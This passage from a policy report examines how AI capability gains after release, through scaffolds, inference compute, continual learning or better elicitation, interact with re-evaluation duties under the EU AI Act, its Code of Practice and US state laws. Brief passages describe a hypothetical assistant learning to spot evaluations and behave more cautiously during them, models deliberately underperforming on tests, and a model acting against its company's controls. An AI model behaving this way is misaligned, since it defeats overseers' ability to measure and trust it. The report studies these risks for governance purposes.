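C₀ is the gain from the largest group. At k = 1 the gains would multiply in full, and at k = 0 only the largest group would count. They chose k = 0.6, largely by judgement. The first two columns of the table give their results for several values of k, with growth converted from powers of ten. The other columns apply the margin formula.

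| Assumed k | Growth in a year | Doubling time | How long a margin of 6 lasts | Margin needed for a six-month interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4-fold | 6.0 months | 15.6 months | 2.0 |
| 0.45 | 6-fold | 4.5 months | 11.7 months | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 9.3 months | 3.2 |
| 0.8 | 40-fold | 2.3 months | 5.8 months | 6.3 |

The four-month doubling time in the earlier example is close to their central estimate. But k is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. Applying the formula to their group totals for October 2023 gives a combined gain of about 1,200 with k = 0.3 and about 2.4 million with k = 0.8.

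The central figure also has known biases. Later enhancements often used more computing power than earlier ones, which inflates the trend, while the list probably left out many enhancements, which lowers it. Lifland and colleagues expected these errors to roughly cancel out. A more serious problem is that the enhancements were tested on different models, whereas a safety margin depends on how much one fixed model improves. Lifland and colleagues recommended experiments that add enhancements to the same model one after another.

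Pimpale and colleagues forecast test scores instead of compute multipliers. They used a model's release date to predict how highly users would rate it against other models, then used that rating to predict its benchmark score. On past data, the method's typical error for leading models was about 10 percentage points. For January 2026, they forecast a score on the software benchmark of 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best public scaffolds. On a hacking benchmark, the forecasts were 55% and 66%. They suspected that the gap was smaller in hacking because people had put far less effort into eliciting models' hacking ability. If so, a small gap between ordinary and expert testing may only mean that few experts have tried. The forecasts leave out the effect of much larger inference budgets, and they predict the scores of new models, not the improvement of old ones.

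The most thoroughly checked work is *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026). They used results from thousands of open-weight models to estimate the score that only the top 2% of fine-tuned models exceed at a given amount of pre-training compute. They fitted this limit on models from one period and checked it against models from the next. The limit barely moved on four of six benchmarks, shifted somewhat on instruction-following, and kept rising in advanced mathematics. This is reassuring for some abilities, but it confirms that one doubling time does not fit all of them. Zhang and colleagues tested newer models with the same procedure as older ones, so their results are little help in predicting the effect of a new scaffold. They also warn that a new kind of training recipe could raise the limit.

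Goemans and colleagues think forecasting is most promising for gains from extra inference compute, where regular patterns are emerging. They consider gains from scaffolds harder to extrapolate. These forecasts can help a regulator choose the first re-evaluation interval, but they are too weak to justify skipping a test, especially since a new scaffold could suddenly use up a margin.

### Models that learn while people use them

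Re-evaluation normally relies on developers freezing a model's weights before testing and releasing it, so that testers and users have the same model. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) considers what would happen with continual learning, in which the weights change during use. Current chatbots' memory features instead look up stored notes without changing the weights.

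The post describes a hypothetical programming assistant, CodeBot, that learns whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. As security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, it becomes better at exploiting such flaws. Users who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, so CodeBot gradually refuses less. It may also learn to recognise evaluations by their style and behave more cautiously during them. After six months, the original evaluation no longer describes CodeBot, even though nobody has attacked it. Constant testing could also teach CodeBot how to pass the tests.

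In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Lawfare, 2025), Wilf-Townsend applies the same concern to the law. A model that passed an audit could gain dangerous knowledge long afterward, while a pharmaceutical company uses it for ordinary research. Training compute would become a worse guide to which models need regulating. If each user's copy learned separately, there would be at least as many models as users.

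A provider that hosts the model can still test a fixed version of it by saving a copy of the weights on any day and switching off learning in that copy, which also prevents the copy from learning from the test. Wilf-Townsend mentions that Cursor updates its Tab programming model several times a day, and each update is still a distinct version. Learning after release does affect how long a result stays valid and how many versions need testing. Testing them all could become unmanageable if every user has different weights, and impossible if the learning happens on users' own machines.

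The Oxford post suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its evaluated state, with automatic re-evaluation if it exceeds the limit. It also suggests logging what the model learns and separating the parts that learn from the parts responsible for safe behaviour. It notes that none of these ideas is fully developed. A drift limit would need a measure that connects changes in the weights to changes in dangerous abilities, and no mature measure exists.

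General-purpose models do not seem to have reached this point as of late 2026. Wilf-Townsend found in December 2025 that no AI laboratory had released one that learns from everyday use. In June 2026, Goemans and colleagues still described current language models as largely static, because new learning tends to damage old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that someone would solve continual learning satisfactorily in 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Google has built a prototype called Hope, whose parts learn at different speeds, but an IBM engineer quoted in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* says its results do not resolve forgetting.

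Continual learning is further along in narrow systems. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a commercial machine-vision product that adapts to changes on a production line. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) tested continual learning on five years of Bosch data covering 25 product configurations and found that it reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with other methods. Neither system poses dangers close to those that frontier evaluations test for.

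Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* sets out the view that a model might not need to change its weights to learn if it could keep six months of work in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. Testers would then still have fixed weights to examine, but after six months the model might do things that it could not do on its first day.

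## What do statutes require when a released model becomes more capable?

A law that requires a new test only when the developer changes or re-releases a model will miss capability gains that occur without a change to the weights. The EU's AI Act avoids this in principle by making the developer's main duties continuous, but it sets no date for the next test. California's and New York's laws are more specific about when a developer must publish something, usually when it releases a new or changed model.

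The AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and calls that company the provider. Its chapter on these models has applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces that chapter through its AI Office.

### How a model enters the systemic-risk category

The heaviest duties apply only to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the model's reach or its effects on matters such as public health and security.

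Article 51 of the AI Act, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in its current form, classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if suitable technical tools and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

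The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include parameter count, training data, training compute, benchmark results and number of users. They also include the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. A scaffold that gives a model new tools can therefore count towards designation, even if the model's training compute is far below 10^25 FLOP.

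High-impact capabilities are defined relative to the leading models, which fits poorly with the purpose of re-evaluation. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission confirms that the threshold is not fixed and that it expects it to change over time. The level at which a capability becomes dangerous, however, is normally fixed. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon does not become safer because newer models can do more. A released model could therefore gain a dangerous ability and still fall short of the definition if the leading models had improved even faster. The presumption largely covers this gap for models above 10^25 FLOP, but for smaller models the only remaining protection is designation.

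### When a provider must notify the Commission

Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the capability condition, or after the provider learns that it will. Read literally, this would cover a provider that discovers from new benchmark results that its small model now matches the most advanced ones.

The Commission reads the duty more narrowly. Under its guidelines, only training compute can trigger the duty until the Commission adopts further benchmarks through secondary legislation. This happens when a model passes 10^25 FLOP, or when someone modifies a model with high-impact capabilities using enough further training. Adding a scaffold uses no training compute, so on this reading it never triggers a notification. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission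 has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so most providers will probably follow them.

A provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP may argue to the Commission that the model nevertheless lacks high-impact capabilities. It should support this with actual or forecast benchmark results, and the guidelines strongly advise adding other relevant information, such as expected tool use. If the Commission accepts the argument, the heavier duties no longer apply, but the provider must notify the Commission again if any of the facts behind the decision change substantially.

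Suppose a provider obtained its exemption partly because its model solved 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and a new scaffold raises this to 60%. The provider would have to notify again because a fact the Commission relied on has changed, even though the weights are the same. This is the clearest capability trigger in the EU rules, though it covers very few models. It also shows that the Commission can write such a trigger when it has a recorded capability level to compare with.

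### Does training after release count towards the threshold?

The European Commission's *Recital 111* is one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. It includes in the compute total work meant to make the model more capable "prior to deployment", such as fine-tuning. Taken alone, this suggests that fine-tuning after release does not count.

The recital does not clearly exclude computation used after deployment. Article 51 refers to the cumulative computation used for a model's training and does not mention deployment, and a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it. The word "includes" also means that the recital does not limit the count to the computation it lists.

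Under the guidelines, a provider whose estimate is below 10^25 FLOP must keep monitoring its compute throughout the model's lifecycle. The general rule is to count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, so fine-tuning by the provider after release counts. Evaluations that only measure the model do not count. Inference compute used for users' requests is not training compute, so increasing users' token budgets adds nothing to the total.

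Even on the broader view, later fine-tuning will rarely move a model across the threshold. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would need twelve rounds of fine-tuning to pass 10^25 FLOP if each round added 1% of the original compute, which is more than Davidson and colleagues considered typical in 2023. A model that started at half the threshold would need more than a hundred. A provider that uses much more compute for later training would get there sooner. The guidelines also allow a 30% error in the provider's estimate, so a model reported at 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25. That permitted error is larger than the effect of all twelve rounds.

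Distillation creates a further gap because the guidelines exclude the compute used to train the stronger "parent" model. A small model that learned a great deal from a large one may therefore remain well below 10^25 FLOP. But providers must count the compute used to generate training data that is not publicly accessible, including data they later discard.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, predicted that the threshold would matter more in practice than the word "presumption" implies. The AI Office has limited staff, and a number gives it a simple way to choose which models to examine. Caputo also doubted that the threshold would capture the gains of reasoning models, unless one stretched the phrase about training computation "quite far". The guidelines have not stretched it that far. The Commission can still designate a small model, but someone first has to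 bring that model to its attention.

### Which continuing duties does a gain set off?

Once a model is on the market, Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires its provider to keep two sets of documents up to date. The first is technical documentation, which includes the model's evaluation results and which the AI Office can request. The second must give companies that build the model into their own products a good understanding of what it can and cannot do. These duties also apply to general-purpose models below the systemic-risk level, except free and open-source ones.

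Article 53 does not require a provider to test its model again with a better scaffold, but a provider that does so must record the new result in the technical documentation. The duty goes slightly further for the documents written for other companies. If they say the model cannot do something that it now does with a common scaffold, they no longer give a good understanding of its capabilities, and the provider should correct them. Correcting them does not oblige the provider to reconsider whether to keep offering the model.

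Article 55 contains the duties specific to systemic-risk models. The most relevant one requires the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use. Use includes running the model in a third party's scaffold or applying a better prompting technique. *Recital 110*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, states that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and can arise along its entire lifecycle. Recital 114 states that providers should "continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks".

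If a provider learns of a scaffold that makes its model much better at hacking, it must therefore include that evidence in its continuous assessment, even though it has changed nothing itself. The group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 built such a scaffold around one of the company's products. The duty is less clear for a provider that has not heard of the scaffold. Continuous assessment presumably requires some effort to look for such scaffolds, but the Act does not specify how much.

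Article 55 also requires the provider to evaluate the model with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". Arguably, an evaluation stops meeting this standard once testers have a much better elicitation method. On a narrower reading, the standard concerns the methods available when the provider carried out the evaluation. Recital 114 gives this reading some support because it emphasises evaluation before the model first goes on the market. But this reading is hard to reconcile with continuous risk assessment, since a provider can hardly assess a present risk with a measurement it knows is too low.

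The duty to report serious incidents usually starts too late. For AI systems, Article 3 defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or serious harm to property. The Commission uses essentially the same list for models but adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's parameters.

Article 55 also requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and the equipment it runs on, and Recital 115 extends this requirement across the model's lifecycle where appropriate. The duty can become stricter even if the weights don't change. If a new elicitation method shows that a model is much more useful for attacks than its developer thought, thieves have more reason to steal it, and protection that was adequate at release may no longer be adequate.

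The weakness here is that the guidelines set no maximum interval between thorough assessments. They describe continuous assessment as a possible mix of ongoing measures and more thorough ones, which the provider carries out at regular intervals and before key decisions. In the earlier example, a safety margin of 6 lasted about ten months when attainable capability doubled every four months. Testing every six months or every two years would be regular, but only the six-month schedule would find the problem before the margin ran out.

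Leaving the interval open is defensible because enhancements arrive irregularly and affect some models much more than others, so a single legal interval would often be wrong. The guidelines also require measures to be proportionate to the risk. But without a fixed interval, neither the provider nor the Commission can easily tell when a provider has broken the rule. Providers may show compliance by following the EU Code of Practice, which sets more specific triggers.

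The Act sets a firmer trigger for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in recruitment or medical devices, which need a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The definition does not cover general-purpose models, so a provider cannot use it to decide when to retest one. Adding a new scaffold to a high-risk system could be a substantial modification, but the new assessment would concern that system and its intended purpose.

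### One model throughout its lifecycle

In the Commission's view, a model remains the same model when its provider updates it. Its lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and includes any later development by the provider or on its behalf, before or after release. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) compares this with the Commission's earlier draft, under which a provider's own modification, including fine-tuning, could have created a new model.

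The two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview described earlier would thus be one model, as would a series of releases under different names if the provider developed them all from the same large pre-training run. Renaming a model does not end the provider's continuing duties, and the model's earlier training compute still counts towards the threshold.

The disadvantage is that an update does not restart the process. The Act defines placing on the market as first making a model available in the EU, so releasing an update that still counts as the same model is not a new placing. The provider must keep its documents current and continue its risk assessment, but the Act requires no new notification and lists no tests that the provider must complete before switching users to the update.

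The final approach seems more workable than treating every update as a new model, which the draft went some way towards doing, provided that the Commission insists on a thorough assessment before major updates. Treating every update as a new model would have given re-evaluation a clear date, but it would also have produced a large number of nominally new models, many of them almost identical to the last, and encouraged disputes over how much fine-tuning makes a new one. The guidelines refer to "key decisions in the lifecycle", which gives the Commission a basis for insisting on an assessment, but they do not state that releasing an update is such a decision.

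Outsiders who modify a model are treated differently. They generally become the provider of a new model only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. Adding a scaffold usually does not create a new model either. According to the European Commission, an AI agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself an AI system. If the model's original provider builds the agent, it keeps its duties for the model in addition to any duties for the system. Caputo considered the Act's focus on models a weakness because agents and other systems may become important sources of risk in their own right.

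### What can the Commission do about a more capable model?

The scientific panel and the Commission partly substitute for a fixed testing schedule. Suppose a provider trained a hosted model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and someone later publishes a scaffold that lets it match the leading models at finding software vulnerabilities. On the Commission's reading, the provider has no duty to notify. But Article 90 lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions of Article 51. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons.

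The Commission can then request documents and information from the provider under Article 91. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the provider's ordinary programming interface or by deeper technical means, including source code. If a model is already in the systemic-risk category, the Commission can also evaluate it to investigate the risk, particularly after a qualified alert. The small model in the example is not in that category, but the Commission can designate it under Article 52. The duties in Article 55 then begin when the provider is informed of the decision. After six months, the provider may ask the Commission to reconsider, but must give new and detailed reasons.

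Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has identified, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching its original duties or for refusing to provide information, give access for an evaluation or take a measure that the Commission has requested.

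These powers allow the EU to respond when a model becomes more capable without a change to its weights, but the panel does not have to send an alert, and the Commission does not have to act on one. The AI Office also has to know about the scaffold. Withdrawing or recalling a model achieves little once its weights are public.

The Commission could not use its enforcement powers until 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. During that first year, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office would treat providers as acting in good faith if they followed the Code but had not yet carried out every commitment. At the start of October 2026, the Commission had been able to use its powers for only two months, so there is no settled practice yet on how often a provider has to retest. According to the guidelines, providers that do not follow the Code can expect more requests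 for information and for access to their models, including questions about modifications made during the model's lifecycle.

### Older models and the 2026 amendments

Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The guidelines apply this deadline to "such models throughout their entire lifecycle". In the Commission's view, a model released in July 2025 and fine-tuned every month since is still the same model and keeps the later deadline, even if it can now do far more than at release. The provider loses the extra time only for a model that comes from a new large pre-training run.

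The Commission also does not require providers to retrain an older model or make it unlearn material if this is impossible or would impose a disproportionate burden on them, but they must disclose and justify such cases in their copyright policy and training summary. This exemption does not cover testing the model, which requires only the current weights.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation meant to simplify the rules. It took effect on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendments keep the duties for general-purpose models described above and add no date for re-evaluation. The independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* finds that they rolled back nothing already in force. They postponed the duties for high-risk systems, by 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III and by 12 months for the products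 listed in Annex I. The firmer trigger, substantial modification, will therefore take longer to have any effect.

### California

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. That total expressly includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer, a point Recital 111 leaves unclear. The law counts only training, so better scaffolds and larger inference budgets cannot bring a smaller model under it.

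A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report, including the results and the role of any outside evaluators.

The statute does not define a substantial modification, but it requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a report. One developer could include a large increase in inference compute or a powerful new scaffold, while another could include only changes to the weights. A scaffold built by an outsider would probably not count under either policy, because the developer has not deployed a modified version.

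SB 53 also requires large developers to send summaries of risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The summaries cover catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models, for example a model that acts against the company's own controls, so the law does not require quarterly re-evaluation of released models. The summaries may show that an unchanged model has become more dangerous, but only in internal use, and only if the developer has carried out an assessment to summarise.

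SB 53 also requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, but this review doesn't require them to retest each model. The law also requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a developer's framework promises to retest its models every six months, failing to do so can lead to a civil penalty of up to $1 million. This makes voluntary promises to re-evaluate enforceable, but it has little effect on developers that promise little, and it gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep such promises vague.

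### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to review their safety protocols every year to account for changes in their models' capabilities. Later amendments brought the law much closer to California's SB 53, requiring published frameworks and reports for new or substantially modified models. This makes compliance easier for companies that operate in both states, but both laws share a weakness, because a developer that leaves its model alone has no new release to report on, even if outsiders have made the model much more capable.

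New York and California both require developers to report critical safety incidents. The deadline is ordinarily 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, but it is shorter when there is an imminent danger to life. Reporting an incident may prompt a developer to test a model again, but the duty to report arises from the incident rather than from a measured gain in capability.

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. Because these take place whether or not the developer has modified its models, they could catch capability gains that a release-based rule would miss. But an auditor who only checks that a company followed its own framework could approve a company whose framework never mentions re-testing. Auditors would be much more likely to find out-of-date results if they asked whether the evidence still describes the model as currently deployed.

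### The yearly duty that California rejected

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, came closer to a true re-evaluation duty. It would have required developers of the largest models to re-evaluate their procedures, protections, capabilities and safeguards every year, even if a model's weights had not changed. The inclusion of capabilities made this more than a review of the company's paperwork.

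The bill also covered derivatives, which included unmodified copies, copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations, and copies combined with other software, such as scaffolded models. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Anyone who fine-tuned a model with more computation than the limit, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model.

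This approach was attractive because the original developer usually knows the model best and has the money to test it. Opponents objected that the developer of an open-weight model cannot control what strangers do with it, and might not release the model if it remained responsible for their changes. Newsom instead justified his veto by arguing that a law based on cost and size could overlook smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous. That is a good argument against using training compute alone, but not against yearly re-evaluation. SB 53 nevertheless kept a compute threshold and dropped the yearly re-evaluation of capabilities.

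The table compares the duties that a capability gain after release is most likely to trigger. "Unchanged weights" refers to a gain from a scaffold, more inference compute or better elicitation.

| Law | What is covered | Trigger | Deadline | Does a gain with unchanged weights count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 52 | Models with high-impact capabilities | On the Commission's reading, a training-compute threshold | Two weeks | No, unless it changes the facts behind an earlier exemption |
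| AI Act, Article 53 | General-purpose models, with an open-source exemption below the systemic-risk level | Documentation is no longer up to date | None stated | Partly: documents may need correcting, but no new test is required |
| AI Act, Article 55 | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Continuous duty to assess and mitigate risk | No fixed interval | Yes, though the required effort and timing are unclear |
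| AI Act, Articles 90 to 93 | General-purpose models, with some powers limited to those with systemic risk | An alert or the Commission's own decision | None | Yes, if the Commission chooses to act |
| SB 53, transparency report | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | New or substantially modified model | Before or at deployment | Usually no, though the developer may define modification more broadly |
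| SB 53, risk summaries | Large developers' internal use of their models | Set schedule | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Only if the developer's assessment of internal use includes it |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Large frontier developers | New or substantially modified model | Before or at deployment, from 2027 | Usually no |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Annual audit | Yearly from 2028 | Possibly, depending on what the auditor examines |
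| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The largest models and their derivatives | Yearly re-evaluation | Every year | Yes |

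## When does the EU Code of Practice require a new assessment?

Companies that follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must reassess a released model before they make a change that matters for safety, and within a reasonable time after they learn that their last assessment no longer holds. In most cases, they must also reassess their most capable models every six months. The AI Act itself requires providers of the most capable models to assess risk continuously, but it doesn't set an interval or specify which events require new testing.

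### A voluntary way to show compliance

Independent experts drafted the Code for the Commission, which published the final version on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security Chapter contains the rules on re-evaluation and applies only to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full text, along with a statement from the experts who led the drafting, who assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

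Companies choose whether to sign the Code. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, according to Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The Act reserves a "presumption of conformity" for European harmonised standards, and the Code is only an interim measure until those are ready. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore overstates the benefit to signatories when it describes it as a "presumption of conformity". Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* notes that following the Code alone does not guarantee compliance.

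The Code had 29 signatories in February 2026, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, and says xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. Many of the 29 probably have no model in the systemic-risk category, so that chapter does not yet affect them in practice.

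Meta refused to sign the Code, but the Act still applies to it. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects companies to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. The Code's triggers for a new assessment are therefore likely to influence how the AI Office judges non-signatories too.

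### Lighter tests and monitoring after release

Under Measure 1.2, a signatory must run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated benchmarks, throughout a model's life. The signatory chooses the trigger points and justifies them in its safety framework. It can define them by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or affordances (what the model's surroundings allow it to do). For example, a signatory could run a set of hacking tasks every month, and again whenever it doubles its customers' token limit.

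A worrying result can lead to a broader assessment or to the full process. In the full process, the provider identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. The analysis must always cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

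The lighter tests are a weak early warning because they do not have to meet the Code's standard for elicitation. A company could run them every month with last year's scaffold and miss what outsiders get the model to do with a better one.

Measure 3.5 offers more protection against gains that start outside the company. It requires signatories to conduct appropriate monitoring to find out whether the risks might have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. The suggested methods include watching software repositories and public forums, setting up public leaderboards and supporting academic research, much as Goemans and colleagues proposed. Signatories must take these methods into account but don't have to use them all.

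The company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, including its written reasoning if available, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions, and its disclosure procedure normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. Outsiders can therefore show that a model has become more dangerous even if its developer disagrees. This right of access does not cover a stronger, specialised version that the company uses only internally.

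The AI Office discussed this monitoring with signatories on 17 July 2026, at the fourth meeting of a taskforce on applying the Code. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the AI Office explained how data on actual use can complement tests done before release. Such data can't show an ability that nobody has used. Measure 3.5 already required monitoring in the 2025 text, although *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026), in the German trade magazine Digital Magazin, presents it as a move from one-off tests to continuous observation.

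### Margins and conditions set in advance

Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin for later capability gains, under-elicitation and the failure of safeguards. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be or how long it should last.

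Under the earlier formula, the margin needed for a six-month interval depends heavily on the assumed growth rate and on how much the first test may have missed. The AI Office would need to know a company's assumptions to judge whether its margin was appropriate.

CSET points out that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, although setting the tiers in advance makes it harder to relax them just before a release. Some safety frameworks also contain a marginal-risk clause, under which a company may deploy a more capable model because competitors are already deploying potentially unsafe ones. At the July meeting, the AI Office said that companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Without these limits, a company could reassess a model, find that it had become more dangerous, and keep offering it because a competitor's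 model was equally dangerous.

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with a model only if the model's risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon won't be, the signatory must act to make them acceptable, which may mean adding safeguards, restricting access, or withdrawing or recalling the model. It must then carry out another round of assessment. On a natural reading, continuing to offer a released model counts as proceeding with it, so a bad result requires the signatory to reconsider the release.

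Measure 7.2 lets the provider write its own triggers for a new assessment. The Model Report must explain why the risks are acceptable, including details of the safety margin, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would fail. A useful condition would be that, with a public scaffold, the model solves more than 45% of a named set of hacking tasks. Anyone with access to the model and the tasks could check this. A condition such as "a major change in the threat landscape" would be much less useful because the provider could argue that any change wasn't major.

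The Model Report must also describe in general terms how the provider intends to develop the model further over the next six months. This gives the AI Office some warning of the provider's planned enhancements, but not of those that outsiders will build.

### What requires an updated Model Report

The main re-evaluation duty is in Measure 7.6. A signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". The Safety and Security Chapter gives five examples of such grounds:

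- One of the conditions that the provider listed under Measure 7.2 has occurred.
- The model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies or affordances have changed or will change materially, for instance through further training, additional tools or more inference compute.
- The model's use, or the way people build it into AI systems, has changed or will change materially.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
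- New developments suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate, or evaluation methods have materially improved.

Unlike any of the statutes compared earlier, the list explicitly covers changes to the weights, the model's surroundings and elicitation. Read too literally, it would require many pointless updates. For example, further training that makes a model much better at translation is a material change in capability, but it does not undermine a justification about hacking. A more sensible reading requires an update when a listed event gives the provider reason to doubt its justification.

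The update must use the results of a full assessment, although the provider can keep parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists only two of the five examples as reasons to repeat the full process, which looks like a misreading. Measure 1.2 refers to the first and third paragraphs of Measure 7.6, which contain all five examples and the six-month rule, but the overview gives the first and third examples instead.

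When a provider deliberately changes a model, it must complete the assessment and the update before it makes the change available. For other grounds, it should finish within a "reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of them. The Code does not define that period, but it does set deadlines of between two and fifteen days for initial reports of serious incidents.

A reasonable time is probably at least a month. Under the Code, evaluators need at least 20 business days for most risks and methods, and the provider then has to analyse the results and write the report. The provider must normally give the AI Office the update within five business days of approving it. In the meantime, the provider can reduce the risk by restricting access, and Measure 4.2 requires it to act if the risks are no longer acceptable.

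### The six-month update and its exceptions

Signatories must also send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for any model that is among their most capable on the market. Each model is compared only with the signatory's own models, so the rule also covers signatories whose best model is well behind the frontier. It stops covering a model once the signatory offers clearly better ones, even if many people still use the old one.

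This fits the earlier evidence that strong recent models usually have the most to gain, but older models can improve too. Once a model leaves the top group, only an event can trigger an update.

The provider can skip the six-month update in three cases:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The company will release a more capable model in less than a month.
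- The model qualifies as similarly safe or safer than a reference model for every identified risk.

In the first case, the provider needs evidence that nothing has changed, and an old benchmark with an old scaffold can't provide it. The wording is fairly strict because it omits "materially", so even a small change in capability should require an update.

Under the second case, a company that releases models quickly might never owe a six-month update. If it releases a better model every six months, the next release will be less than a month away each time an update is nearly due, and afterwards the old model may no longer be among the company's most capable. The company would still have to assess every new model and respond to events that undermined its older reports. The Code does not say what happens if the company claims the exception and then postpones the new release.

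### How hard must the new tests try?

The model evaluations in a full assessment must meet Appendix 3.2, which requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation. Testers must minimise both under-elicitation and the risk that the model deliberately performs badly. They can do this by, for example, adjusting inference compute, scaffolds, tools, prompts and fine-tuning.

The appendix requires testers, at a minimum, to get as much out of the model as the relevant attackers could and to match its expected use, including the scaffolds and tools that customers are likely to have. If the provider knows that similar models already run in a certain kind of scaffold and can't rule out the same use of its own model, it must test for that as well.

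This is the actor-based standard discussed earlier, but the Code leaves the provider to describe the actor. For security against theft, the Code defines outside attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. An evaluator could use a similar description for elicitation, which would give the AI Office something to check. The Code does not require this, and a state could spend far more than €1 million.

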